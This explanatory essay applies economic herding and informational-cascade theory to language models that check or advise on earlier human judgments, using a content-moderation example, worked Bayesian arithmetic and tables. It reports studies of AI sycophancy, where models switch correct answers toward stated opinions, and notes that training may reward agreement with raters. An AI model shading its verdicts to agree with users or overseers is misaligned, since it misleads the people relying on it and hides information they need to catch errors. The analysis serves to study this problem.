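# Informational cascades when AI advisors anchor on prior human judgments

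## What it means for an AI advisor to follow an earlier judgment

A moderator at a social media company reads a reported post, decides that it breaks no rules and labels it "acceptable". The company then sends the post and the label to a large language model and asks it to check the decision. The model also answers "acceptable", but it would have answered "violates the rules" if it hadn't been given the label.

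A model in this position is an AI overseer, meaning a model whose job is to check decisions, labels or outputs, including those of people. Something similar happens when people ask a model for advice and mention what they or a colleague already think. For example, a doctor might type in a suspected diagnosis, or an editor might pass on the first reviewer's score. The model's answer often moves toward that opinion. Economists have studied this behavior in people, which they call herding, since the early 1990s, and they have worked out when it makes sense to follow others and what a group loses when everyone does. Their theories may not apply to models. The label might move the model because moderators are usually right, but it might also move the model the way any stray number in a prompt would, or because training rewarded agreement.

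### Measuring the pull of an opinion

An opinion reaches a model as text in the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers. The wording can be tentative or forceful. *Authority Bias in Language Models*, a 2026 study of how models treat sources, used a graded series of notes, from "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y" to "According to the verified source, it is X." The framing or tone of a question can also convey an opinion, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* An opinion can also come as a challenge after the model has answered.

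In herding theory, the moderator's label is a public signal, meaning an earlier choice, label or opinion that later decision-makers can see. Each decision-maker also has a private signal, which is evidence that the others cannot see. These terms fit the moderator and the model only loosely because both read the same post, but the moderator cannot see how the model interprets it. The natural stand-in for that interpretation is the model's independent answer, which it gives to the same question when the prompt contains no one's opinion. Deference is the movement of an answer toward a stated opinion. The term implies no fault, since a sensible advisor should show some deference.

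Most of the experiments resemble that of Shapira and colleagues, who put each multiple-choice question to a model twice, once on its own and once with a claim that supports a particular wrong option. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, count only the questions that the model got right on its own, and measure how often it switches to the wrong option when the prompt recommends it. They add a caution that applies to the whole method: a switch shows that the answer was unstable, but it doesn't prove that the model knew the answer or that deferring was irrational. *Pander Score* (2026) measures a slope instead of counting switches. It uses many prompts about the same claim, written by users who seem to believe it more or less strongly, and estimates how much the model's expressed confidence rises with the user's. A slope of zero means that the user's stance makes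 no difference, and a negative slope means that the model's confidence falls as the user's rises.

Measured deference differs between models and can vary widely between tests of the same model, so a claim about deference should specify the task. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites work by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer to factual questions 78 percent of the time. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) instead tested whether models' judgments of situations depended on the user's perspective, by comparing them with judgments of a third-person version. Claude Sonnet 5 and two other leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, where 0.5 means no dependence.

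The independent answer is also an imperfect baseline. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a single answer is a noisy estimate of its average answer. The model may also change its answer without changing its assessment. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had models evaluate opinions independently and then reply to the people who held them. Models that had disagreed with an opinion often partially agreed or took no stance in their replies. Comparing the two answers detects this softening, but doesn't show whether the model treated the opinion as evidence or only phrased its reply more kindly.

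### How much an opinion should count

How far should the model move? Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer if one knows how often each judge is right. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. The odds for a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Even odds give a log-odds of zero, a likely claim has positive log-odds and an unlikely one negative. In this form Bayes' rule is a sum:

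log-odds after hearing the opinion = log-odds before + log (probability of hearing it if the claim is true ÷ probability of hearing it if the claim is false)

The last term is the weight of the opinion. An opinion that one would hear equally often whether the claim is true or false has a weight of zero, however confidently someone states it. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds, as in Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*.

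Suppose that half of all reported posts are acceptable, that the moderator is right about 80 percent of posts of either kind, and that the model on its own is right about two-thirds of them. The moderator's "acceptable" is four times as likely for an acceptable post as for one that breaks the rules (80 percent against 20), so it counts as +2 bits. The model's own reading, "violates the rules", is half as likely for an acceptable post as for a bad one, so it counts as −1 bit. The sum is +1 bit, which means odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 percent chance, that the post is acceptable, so the model should answer "acceptable" despite its own reading. If the two accuracies were swapped, the model should keep its own answer. If they were equal, the two opinions would cancel and the chance would stay at 50 percent.

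Weights of evidence can be summed this way when the pieces of evidence are statistically independent, a condition the statistician I. J. Good states in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (2003). Here that means that, among posts of the same kind, a mistake by the moderator must not make a mistake by the model more likely. In practice it often will. For example, both may miss the same coded slur or take the same joke literally. When their errors are correlated in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than the sum suggests. If the model had learned to reproduce every one of this moderator's mistakes, its agreement would add no evidence at all.

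Prompts also rarely state how accurate the moderator is. The model has to estimate this itself, and if it overestimates the moderator's accuracy, it will defer too much even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

### Four explanations for the same switch

Rational herding means following others because their choices are good evidence about the truth. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, starts from the thought that other people's decisions may reflect information that one does not have. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. No referee can judge quality perfectly, so the news should tilt this one toward rejection. The model in the worked example does the same thing with the moderator's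 label. If this explanation is right, a model should move further for a source with a better record, and not at all for a label that someone assigned by tossing a coin. (Some economists use the term more broadly. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, include bank runs and career worries under it. The narrow sense, in which only the evidence counts, is the one that helps to tell the explanations apart.)

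Rational herding can produce an informational cascade, a state in which people choose the same way whatever their private signals say, so later observers learn nothing new from their choices. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) distinguish a cascade from a herd, in which everyone acts alike from some point on, and note that herds can form without cascades. So a model switching its answer on one post is not enough to show a cascade. One would have to show that the model would have answered "acceptable" no matter how it had read the post. With the accuracies assumed above, it would have, because 2 bits outweigh 1 bit in either direction.

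Reputational herding is agreeing with others because agreement makes one look competent to an evaluator. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own, and that this can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the labor market. Devenow and Welch explain that if an investment fails and everyone else made it too, observers can blame the market, whereas a manager who failed alone looks like a bad manager. A language model has no career, but people and programs score its answers in training and sometimes in use. A model that had learned to produce whatever these judges favor could behave like the manager who copies others. Its deference should then depend on who will see the answer. A model that deferred only because the earlier judgment was evidence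 about the truth would not show this pattern, since a moderator's label is equally informative whoever reads the reply.

Anchoring means being pulled toward a value one has seen, even when that value carries no information. In a well-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) adapts that question as a test for language models, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traces how irrelevant numbers in a prompt shift models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Anchoring on a moderator's label is harder to spot because the label is relevant to the answer. One way to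 test for it is to replace the moderator's label with one chosen by coin toss. If the random label moves the model about as much, the moderator's expertise does not explain the shift.

Several of these can operate in the same model at once, and a single switch from "violates" to "acceptable" is consistent with all of them.

Sycophancy is the term AI researchers usually reach for first, but it is left off this list because it names a behavior, a model's agreement with a user's stated view beyond what that view is worth as evidence. If the moderator is the user and the label provides 2 bits of evidence, a model that moves by 5 bits is sycophantic by 3, whether the cause is an inflated estimate of the moderator's accuracy, a trained tendency to please people or plain anchoring. *BASIL* (2025) bases its measurements on this distinction, using Bayes' rule to separate sycophantic shifts from rational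 changes of belief. Shapira and colleagues dispute the usual account of the cause. In their view, factual sycophancy is mostly a failure of the general process by which models revise answers in light of their prompts, which gives too much weight to what the user says.

### Where a habit of agreeing could come from

The usual explanation for this deference is the model's training. A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This stage might teach some deference, since a document that has stated a view tends to stay consistent with it, but this is conjecture. Developers then apply preference training, which pushes the model toward the answers that human raters pick when comparing alternatives. Because people cannot compare every answer that training produces, developers often fit a second model,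 the reward model, to the raters' choices and use it to score answers.

Any preference that raters share can pass into the reward model and from there into the language model. Agreement seems to be one such preference. Earlier research that Shapira and colleagues review found that both people and models fitted to their preferences give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user, so training can reward agreement even when the user is factually wrong. This looks much like reputational herding, with the rater in the role of the labor market. But the manager in the economic theory works out what an evaluator will think and acts on it, while a trained model might have acquired only a habit of agreeing, which would persist when no evaluator is present.

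### Justified for whom?

Even if we knew which explanation was right for a given model, we would still need to ask whether deferring is justified for the one who defers and whether it leaves information for those who come later.

Whether a model was justified in deferring depends on the information it had at the time, not on whether its answer was correct. A moderator with a strong record can be wrong about a particular post, and a careless one can be right by luck. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available when the model answers. By that standard, the model in the worked example was justified in deferring, because it will be right about 80 percent of the time if it follows the moderator, compared with 67 percent on its own.

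A supervisor who sees two verdicts of "acceptable" and takes them for independent opinions would add 2 bits and 1 bit to get 3 bits, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent confidence that the post is fine. But the model would have answered "acceptable" whatever its own reading of the post, so its verdict adds no information and the right figure is the moderator's 80 percent. Had the supervisor seen the model's independent answer, "violates the rules", the figure would have been 67 percent, perhaps low enough to send the post to another person. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues calls this kind of loss an information externality, because following was the best choice for the model but deprived the supervisor of information. A model that ignored the moderator's label would have been wrong more often but more useful to the supervisor.

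The one-word verdict is part of the problem. A model that reported the probability that "acceptable" was correct would have given 67 percent if its own reading was "violates" and 89 percent if its own reading was "acceptable". A supervisor who knew the accuracies could then have worked out which reading the model had made.

The person who receives an AI's advice may be the same person whose earlier judgment the AI followed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who proposes a hypothesis and an AI that replies with examples chosen to fit it. The user takes the examples for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Even without confirmation bias, the user becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth, because the examples were selected to match the hypothesis. A moderator who becomes surer of a label after seeing the model agree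 can make the same mistake, reasoning correctly from the false assumption that the model's opinion is independent.

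## Theory: when following others is rational and when it destroys information

The moderator and the language model form a queue of two, in which the second to decide sees the first's decision. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) separately modelled longer queues. Everyone in their models is rational, wants only to choose correctly and gains nothing from conformity. The queue can still settle on the wrong choice, even when its members' combined evidence would make the right one almost certain.

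### One hundred people and two restaurants

Banerjee introduces the problem with 100 people who must choose between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Before anyone arrives, A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal in favor of one restaurant. The signals are equally reliable, and any of them could be wrong. People arrive one at a time and see where earlier arrivals went, but not why.

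Suppose that 99 of the signals favor B, and that the one person whose signal favors A arrives first. That person goes to A. The second person can infer the first one's signal, which cancels her own signal for B. That leaves only the 51 percent prior for A, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have seen one choice each way, added a signal for B and gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that her choice of A does to the people behind her the herd externality.

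Banerjee's formal model replaces the two restaurants with a continuous line of options, exactly one of which pays. Each person receives a signal with probability *a*. A signal points to the right option with probability *b* and otherwise to a random place on the line. Nobody knows whether the people ahead had signals. If the first two people have conflicting signals, each follows their own. But if they choose the same option, a third person whose signal points elsewhere should join them. The first person's choice is as likely to be right as the third person's signal, and the second person's agreement makes that choice more likely to be right. A second person without a signal would copy the first regardless, while one with a signal would agree only if both were right, so agreement is more likely when the first person was right.

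The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however long the queue, is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*(1 − *b*)). If half the people have signals and half of those signals are right, the chance is one in three. If the same people chose without seeing each other's choices, someone in a large enough crowd would almost certainly find the right option.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The simplest case in the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues has only two options. For example, a line of moderators might each label the same post "acceptable" or "violates the rules", when the post is equally likely beforehand to be either. Each moderator's own reading of the post is a private signal that is right with probability *q*, which is more than one half. Given the truth about the post, the moderators' errors are independent. Each moderator sees all the earlier labels in order, but not the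 others' readings. They all know *q* and know that the others reason in the same way. A moderator whose evidence is exactly balanced tosses a coin.

The first moderator simply labels the post as she reads it. The second repeats the first label if his reading agrees with it. If it doesn't, he has one signal each way and tosses the coin. After two labels, there are three possibilities:

- Both are right, with probability *q* × [*q* + (1 − *q*)/2] = *q*(1 + *q*)/2.
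- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − *q*) × [(1 − *q*) + *q*/2] = (1 − *q*)(2 − *q*)/2.
- They differ, with probability *q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose that both labels are "acceptable" and the third moderator reads the post as a violation. Her reading cancels the first label, which leaves only the second. That label is weak evidence, because a coin toss may have produced it. But the second moderator repeats a correct first label with probability (1 + *q*)/2 and an incorrect one with probability (2 − *q*)/2, so the label still favors "acceptable" whenever *q* is above one half. The third moderator therefore answers "acceptable" against her own reading. She would have given the same answer if her reading had agreed, so her label reveals nothing about her reading, and an informational cascade has begun. The fourth moderator and everyone after her are in the same position.

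If the first two labels differ, they cancel, and the third moderator decides as if first in line. Each new pair is another chance for a cascade to start. The probability that none has started after an even number *n* of moderators is [*q*(1 − *q*)] raised to the power *n*/2. Even when the signals are barely better than guesses, this probability is less than 0.1 percent after ten moderators.

When *q* is 0.7, the chance of a correct cascade after two moderators is 59.5 percent, the chance of a wrong one is 19.5 percent, and the chance of no cascade is 21 percent. If no cascade has formed, the process restarts, so the share of cascades that are correct is 59.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 75 percent. If 101 moderators with the same accuracy labeled the post without seeing each other's labels, the majority would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. If they labeled it one after another,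 seeing the earlier labels, the last moderator would be wrong about one time in four.

A much smaller panel is enough to beat the queue:

| Accuracy of one moderator alone | Accuracy late in the queue | Accuracy of a majority of three who can't see each other's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 65% |
| 70% | 75% | 78% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% |

A reading that is 70 percent accurate provides 1.22 bits of evidence, measured in log-odds. The first label conveys all of it, but the second adds only 0.39 bits because the second moderator may have tossed a coin. Every later label in the cascade adds nothing, so the last moderator in a line of 101 may see a hundred identical labels that together provide 1.61 bits.

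These figures depend on how people break ties. In the revised version of their later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that undecided people follow their own signals. The second label then fully reveals the second reading, and 84 percent of cascades are correct at *q* = 0.7. This is higher, but accuracy still stops rising once a cascade begins.

Joining the cascade makes each moderator right 75 percent of the time instead of 70, so none of them has a selfish reason not to join.

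### Who should go first, and what they should see

A small change in the first moderator's accuracy can have a large effect on the accuracy of later ones. Suppose that everyone is right 70 percent of the time except the first moderator, who is right 71 percent of the time. The second moderator should defer to the first regardless of his own reading, and so should everyone after him, which leaves the whole queue at 71 percent. If the first moderator is instead right 69 percent of the time, the second relies on his own reading, later moderators learn from it, and accuracy late in the queue is about 80 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, in general, everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest rather than slightly more.

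Letting the best-informed person decide last can therefore help. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, where, according to the Talmud, judges voted from most junior to most senior.

Another remedy is to hide the early choices. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In that model, two people who choose independently can pick the same option only if it is the right one, so the rest of the queue can safely follow them. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion may do well to withhold the first one from the second doctor. People who overrate their own judgment also help those behind them learn, because they act on their own signals when they should defer.

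### Why cascades are fragile

The evidence behind a cascade stops growing when the cascade begins, though unanimous agreement and a growing number of followers make it look solid. In the example with 70 percent accuracy, the labels are worth 1.61 bits and a contrary reading is worth 1.22. Any public notice against the herd that is worth more than the difference, 0.39 bits, makes the next moderator's own reading count again. A source that is right 57 percent of the time is good enough, however many moderators have joined the cascade.

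A little public information can also make a correct cascade more likely. When private signals are right 75 percent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent if an average of one public signal arrives along the way, and to 98 percent with an average of ten. But if a public notice comes before anyone has chosen and is slightly more accurate than a private signal, it has the same effect as the slightly better first moderator. Everyone follows it from the start, so nobody's choice reveals their own evidence.

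Tonsillectomy has been proposed as a possible real case. For decades surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils without support from controlled studies. In England in 1938 the rate in some regions was half the national average and in others three times the average, and the only explanation anyone could find was "medical opinion". The practice later declined. Local cascades would produce this pattern, but local habits of medical training might too, so the case illustrates the theory without testing it.

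Cascades are more fragile than other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment for standing out or like to match others, each new member strengthens the group. In a cascade, a rational person should treat the hundredth identical label as no additional evidence, and new evidence should change their mind as easily as it would have changed the third person's.

### What keeps the information flowing

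Stated probabilities would have let the supervisor work out the language model's own reading, and they do the same in a longer queue of moderators. Suppose the first moderator reads the post as acceptable and gives a 70 percent probability that it is. A second who reads it as a violation says 50 percent, and a third who also reads it as a violation says 30 percent. Each number combines all the readings so far, so no information is lost, and the next moderator needs only the latest number and her own reading. The stated probabilities approach the truth as the queue grows.

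The gradation matters here, not the number of options, since people still herd on Banerjee's line, which has infinitely many. A choice that just misses the right point earns no more than one that misses by a lot, so nobody has a reason to move their choice slightly toward their own signal. By the same reasoning, asking an advisor to pick from a list of fifty diagnoses would reveal little about its confidence in the one it picked.

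Even a rough scale can help. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, calculate an upper limit on how often rational people can herd on a wrong extreme. If the strongest possible signal gives 95 percent confidence, the limit is about 5 percent with two options and about 1 percent with four evenly spaced ones. But a scale that stops short of certainty can bring cascades back. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the scale ends at three-quarters, so everyone who is more confident than that enters the same number. Once the shared evidence is strong enough, no private signal can bring anyone back below three-quarters. They also warn that adding a comfortable middle option can do harm if people settle on it too early. A label such as "borderline" might have this effect.

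Very strong private signals can also keep a queue of moderators from settling on the wrong answer. The economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that, with two options, people eventually learn the truth if and only if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. However many moderators have answered "acceptable", one will eventually recognize an obscure slur and be sure enough to disagree. Those who come next know that only strong evidence could have made her do it, so a single dissent can outweigh many earlier agreements. A herd can therefore form without a cascade, because everyone in it may choose alike even though each would have dissented on a strong enough signal.

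That result is less reassuring in practice, because learning can be extremely slow. In some versions of the model, the expected wait until the last wrong choice is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no finite set of data can show whether overwhelming signals are very rare or absent.

Visible results are a third source of information. A bad restaurant should lose its crowd if diners can see whether earlier customers enjoyed their meals, but results show only the quality of what people have tried. In one example from the review, action A yields either 1 or −1 and action B yields either 2 or −2. If A looks good at first and turns out to yield 1, everyone may stay with it and never discover that B would have yielded 2. For the same reason, more accurate online reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, since a reliable good review of one product discourages people from trying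 the other. A moderation team could face a one-sided version of this problem if users appealed wrongful removals but nobody complained about harmful posts that stayed up.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the models so far, everyone knows that the later labels in a cascade add no information. Eyster and Rabin consider "naive" herders who don't realize this. These herders assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's private signal, and overlook that the earlier people were also looking at the choices before theirs.

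The mistake grows quickly. Suppose again that people state probabilities. The second person's number includes the first person's signal, so a naive third person who adds both numbers counts that signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times: once from the first number, once from the second and twice from the third. The fifth counts it eight times and the tenth 256 times.

The table below shows a case in which the first two people have signals for "acceptable" and the next four have signals against it. Signals in this model can have any strength, but these six all have a strength of 70 percent.

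| Person | Own signal | Rational probability of "acceptable" | Naive probability of "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | for | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | against | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | against | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | against | 30% | 99.9% |
| 6 | against | 16% | over 99.99% |

By the sixth person, four of the six signals indicate that the post breaks the rules, but the people in the naive queue are practically certain that it doesn't. Stating probabilities, which protects a rational queue from cascades, doesn't protect this one.

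To see how often this happens, Eyster and Rabin simulated queues in which signals can be arbitrarily strong and people state exact probabilities. Rational people always reach the truth in the long run under these conditions, but naive people became fully confident of the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) identifies and repairs a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, whether right or wrong, without changing the conclusion.

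Rational herds can be often wrong or very sure, but only naive herds can be both. A rational person who starts from even odds can be 99 percent sure of a falsehood no more than about 1 percent of the time, however the group shares its information. Naive herds also become harder to dislodge as they grow, and they can leave people worse off than if they had observed nobody. In one version, three people take turns forever and each gets a new private signal every time. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, yet with some probability all three become certain of the wrong answer. Eyster and Rabin describe their assumption as an extreme simplification that leaves out other errors people make, so the 11 percent shows what this one error can do and is not a forecast of how often real groups go wrong.

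Avoiding double counting can require subtracting an earlier judgment, which may look strange. Suppose a moderator states a probability, and two reviewers see it before stating their own, without seeing each other's reviews. A fourth person sees all three numbers. On the log-odds scale, each review is the moderator's evidence plus the reviewer's own, so adding the two reviews counts the moderator's evidence twice, and the fourth person should subtract the moderator's number from the sum. If the reviews stay the same, a more confident moderator should make the fourth person less confident, because less of the reviewers' support can have come from their own readings. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call this "anti-imitation" and show that rationality requires it in most natural arrangements other than a single line. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022)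 think it is unrealistic to expect people to fully discount repeated information.

People can also discount earlier choices too much. Bikhchandani and colleagues review a model by the economist J. Aislinn Bohren in which only some people see earlier choices. People who badly underestimate how many of their predecessors were copying can become certain of something false, while those who badly overestimate it never settle on anything, because they dismiss even a large majority as imitation.

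### What carries over to a model reading a prompt

A language model that receives a moderator's label is in much the same position as the second person in the queue. If the prompt also gives the moderator's reasons, the model can assess some of the evidence directly and has less to infer from the label.

The assumption that everyone knows the accuracy *q* fits much less well. In the theory, the difference between 69 and 71 percent can decide whether a cascade starts with the second person, but a language model usually has only rough estimates of the moderator's accuracy and its own. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by telling participants how accurate the signals are.

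The theory also assumes that everyone knows the order of moves and who saw what. Suppose a prompt includes only the fact that two moderators, each right 70 percent of the time, labeled a post "acceptable". If they worked independently, the labels provide 2.44 bits of evidence and the post has an 84 percent chance of being acceptable. If the second moderator saw the first label and tossed a coin when in doubt, the chance is 75 percent. If the second simply copied the first, it is 70 percent. The prompt is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect reasoner could not choose between these figures without knowing how the labels were produced. A language model that treats every opinion in its prompt as independent makes the naive herder's mistake.

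Prompts may also leave out the people who did nothing. A report that three users flagged a post is stronger evidence of a problem if five people saw the post than if five thousand did. The review discusses queues of this kind, in which people see how many others adopted something but not how many rejected it. If they also don't know their own place in line, a cascade can form only on adoption, the choice they can see.

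It is doubtful that a moderator and a language model make independent errors, and copies of one model are even less likely to, so ten copies do not provide ten independent judgments. A long sequence of decisions, each made after seeing earlier ones, forms only when the answers go into later prompts, as they can when several AI systems work in turn.

Even then, the strict definition of a cascade may not apply, because a language model can answer differently on different runs. If it answered "acceptable" 95 percent of the time after one reading of the post and 80 percent of the time after the other, a single answer would be very weak evidence of its reading, but repeated runs could show which reading the model had made.

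Finally, everyone in the theory is paid for being right, whereas preference training may have rewarded a language model for pleasing its evaluators.

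## Theory: agreeing in order to look competent

The moderators in the queue all wanted to label the post correctly. Reputational herding can arise when a moderator cares more about what her supervisor thinks of her ability than about getting the label right. Whether it does depends largely on what the supervisor already believes and whether the supervisor ever learns the correct label.

### Judging an advisor by whether it agrees

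Suppose a supervisor is 80 percent sure that a post is acceptable and asks an advisor for a second opinion. The supervisor doesn't know how good the advisor is. The advisor is equally likely to be able, judging posts correctly 90 percent of the time, or to do no better than a coin toss. The supervisor expects an honest report and will never find out whether the post was acceptable.

An able advisor says "acceptable" if the post is acceptable and it reads the post correctly (80% × 90% = 72%), or if the post breaks the rules and it misreads the post (20% × 10% = 2%). That makes 74 percent in all, whereas an advisor that guesses says "acceptable" 50 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the supervisor's new estimate of the chance that the advisor is able:

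- after it agrees, 74 ÷ (74 + 50), or about 60 percent
- after it disagrees, 26 ÷ (26 + 50), or about 34 percent

Anyone who is 80 percent sure of a claim should expect able people to agree with it more often than guessers do, so the supervisor is right to treat agreement as evidence of ability, even with no taste for flattery. But this gives the advisor a reason to say "acceptable" however it reads the post. Even an advisor that knew it was able, and read the post as a violation, would look more competent if it agreed, although its reading would leave only a 31 percent chance that the post was acceptable.

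The reward for agreement grows with the supervisor's confidence. If the supervisor starts out 60 percent confident, the advisor's reputation is 54 percent after agreeing and 46 percent after disagreeing. At 95 percent confidence, the figures are 63 and 22 percent. Agreement brings no reward if the supervisor has no opinion either way, or if the advisor cannot guess the supervisor's opinion.

A supervisor who realizes that the advisor always agrees should ignore its agreement and still see an even chance that the advisor is competent. The advisor then gains nothing by agreeing, and the supervisor loses a second opinion. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because advisors with different evidence all give the same answer. It can last if an unexpected disagreement also wouldn't change the supervisor's view of the advisor's competence.

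Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), use the same inference to explain slanted news. Readers cannot observe the quality of a newspaper's reporting, so they judge it partly by whether the stories fit what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its stories toward its readers' beliefs, even if its owners have no political aims and its readers want only the truth. The slant can leave everyone worse off. It also changes with the audience, just as the advisor would lean toward "violates the rules" for a supervisor who was 80 percent sure of that. In their model, the bias is smaller when readers get independent evidence about what happened, and competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it.

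### When the truth comes out

Suppose an expert panel later reviews the post and tells the supervisor the correct label. The supervisor can then judge the advisor by whether it was right, and agreement no longer matters in itself. The chance that the advisor is able rises to 64 percent (90 ÷ 140) after a correct answer and falls to 17 percent (10 ÷ 60) after a wrong one.

With the panel's check, an advisor that knows it is able should report a violation when it sees one. It thinks that "violates the rules" has a 69 percent chance of being correct, so it can expect an average reputation of 50 percent if it disagrees with the supervisor and 31 percent if it agrees. Without the panel, it could expect 34 percent if it disagreed and 60 percent if it agreed.

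An advisor that is unsure of its own ability is right 70 percent of the time on average, which is weaker evidence than the supervisor's 80 percent confidence that the post is acceptable. After reading the post as a violation, the advisor should still think there is a 63 percent chance that it is acceptable, so agreeing gives it the best chance of looking competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows more generally that, in a choice between two answers, an expert who doesn't know their own ability can report honestly only if the evaluator's initial confidence is no greater than the expert's average accuracy.

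The table compares these cases. In each one the advisor has read the post as a violation, and the supervisor expects an honest report.

| Will the supervisor learn the truth? | Supervisor's initial confidence in "acceptable" | Does the advisor know that it is able? | Average reputation if it agrees | Average reputation if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | Makes no difference | 60% | 34% |
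| Yes | 80% | Yes | 31% | 50% |
| Yes | 80% | No | 47% | 34% |
| Yes | 60% | No | 35% | 46% |

Whenever the truth will come out, this advisor gives the answer it thinks is more likely to be right, as it would if the supervisor rewarded it for accuracy. The check in effect turns reputational herding into rational herding. The supervisor still loses information, because when the unsure advisor says "acceptable", the supervisor never learns that the advisor read the post as a violation.

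The figures also assume that the supervisor expects honest reports from everyone. If advisors know their own ability, those that can only guess have no reason to report their readings, since the supervisor's opinion is more likely to be right. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts who know their own ability still convey some honest information. With the numbers used here, able advisors report honestly, while guessers agree with the supervisor about 81 percent of the time. Guessers disagree less often than able advisors because they run a high risk of exposure when they do. Disagreement therefore raises the supervisor's estimate that an advisor is able from 50 percent to about 58, even before the panel reports.

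### Why a reputation-minded expert shades a forecast

Rational people who judge in turn avoid cascades by stating probabilities, but only if they state them honestly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when reports can vary continuously, an expert who wants to look well informed will almost never report everything honestly, even though the evaluator later sees the truth.

If a forecaster's own analysis points to 6 percent inflation when everyone expects 2 percent, and she trusts the two figures equally, her best estimate is 4 percent. If her client expects her to report the raw result of her analysis and will judge her by how close it comes to actual inflation, she does better to report 4 than 6, because extreme results are more likely to come from poor analysis. But a client who takes the 4 for her raw result will average it with the expected 2 and arrive at 3. If the client understands her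 incentive, he won't take the number at face value, and she can't convey her exact result.

In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) find that experts in their model can still credibly convey the direction of their evidence, but not its strength. The forecaster can tell her client that inflation will be higher than people expect, but not how strongly her analysis points that way. If a language model had similar incentives, asking it for a probability instead of a verdict might recover less information than the theory of cascades suggests.

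Experts may also shade their reports away from the expected answer. If they know their own ability and the evaluator expects honest final estimates, they are tempted to exaggerate, because more capable experts tend to hold more extreme views. Honest reports are possible when an expert's evidence is either exactly right or pure noise. For example, when someone tries to recall a precise location, any answer other than the one that comes to mind has almost no chance of being correct.

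### Managers who share the blame

In the examples so far, the person judging the advisor already had an opinion. Scharfstein and Stein showed that managers can also herd when the person judging them starts with no opinion.

Suppose two investment managers, Ann and Ben, face the same project, which is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each manager has an even chance of being able, and neither knows whether they are. As in the earlier example, able managers read the project correctly 90 percent of the time and the others are right half the time. But if both are able, they see the same evidence and always reach the same reading, right or wrong. Ann decides first, following her own reading. Ben sees her decision but not her reading. Employers eventually learn how the project turned out, even if nobody invested, and judge both managers.

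Ben's reading contradicts Ann's decision. The table shows the probability the market would give to Ben being able in each case, assuming it expects him to follow his own reading. The last column shows what would happen if able managers made their mistakes independently.

| Ben's choice and the outcome | Able managers always read alike | Able managers err independently |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as Ann, both right | 66% | 64% |
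| Different choice, Ben right | 60% | 64% |
| Same choice as Ann, both wrong | 33% | 17% |
| Different choice, Ben wrong | 7% | 17% |
| Average if he copies Ann | 50% | 40% |
| Average if he follows his own reading | 33% | 40% |

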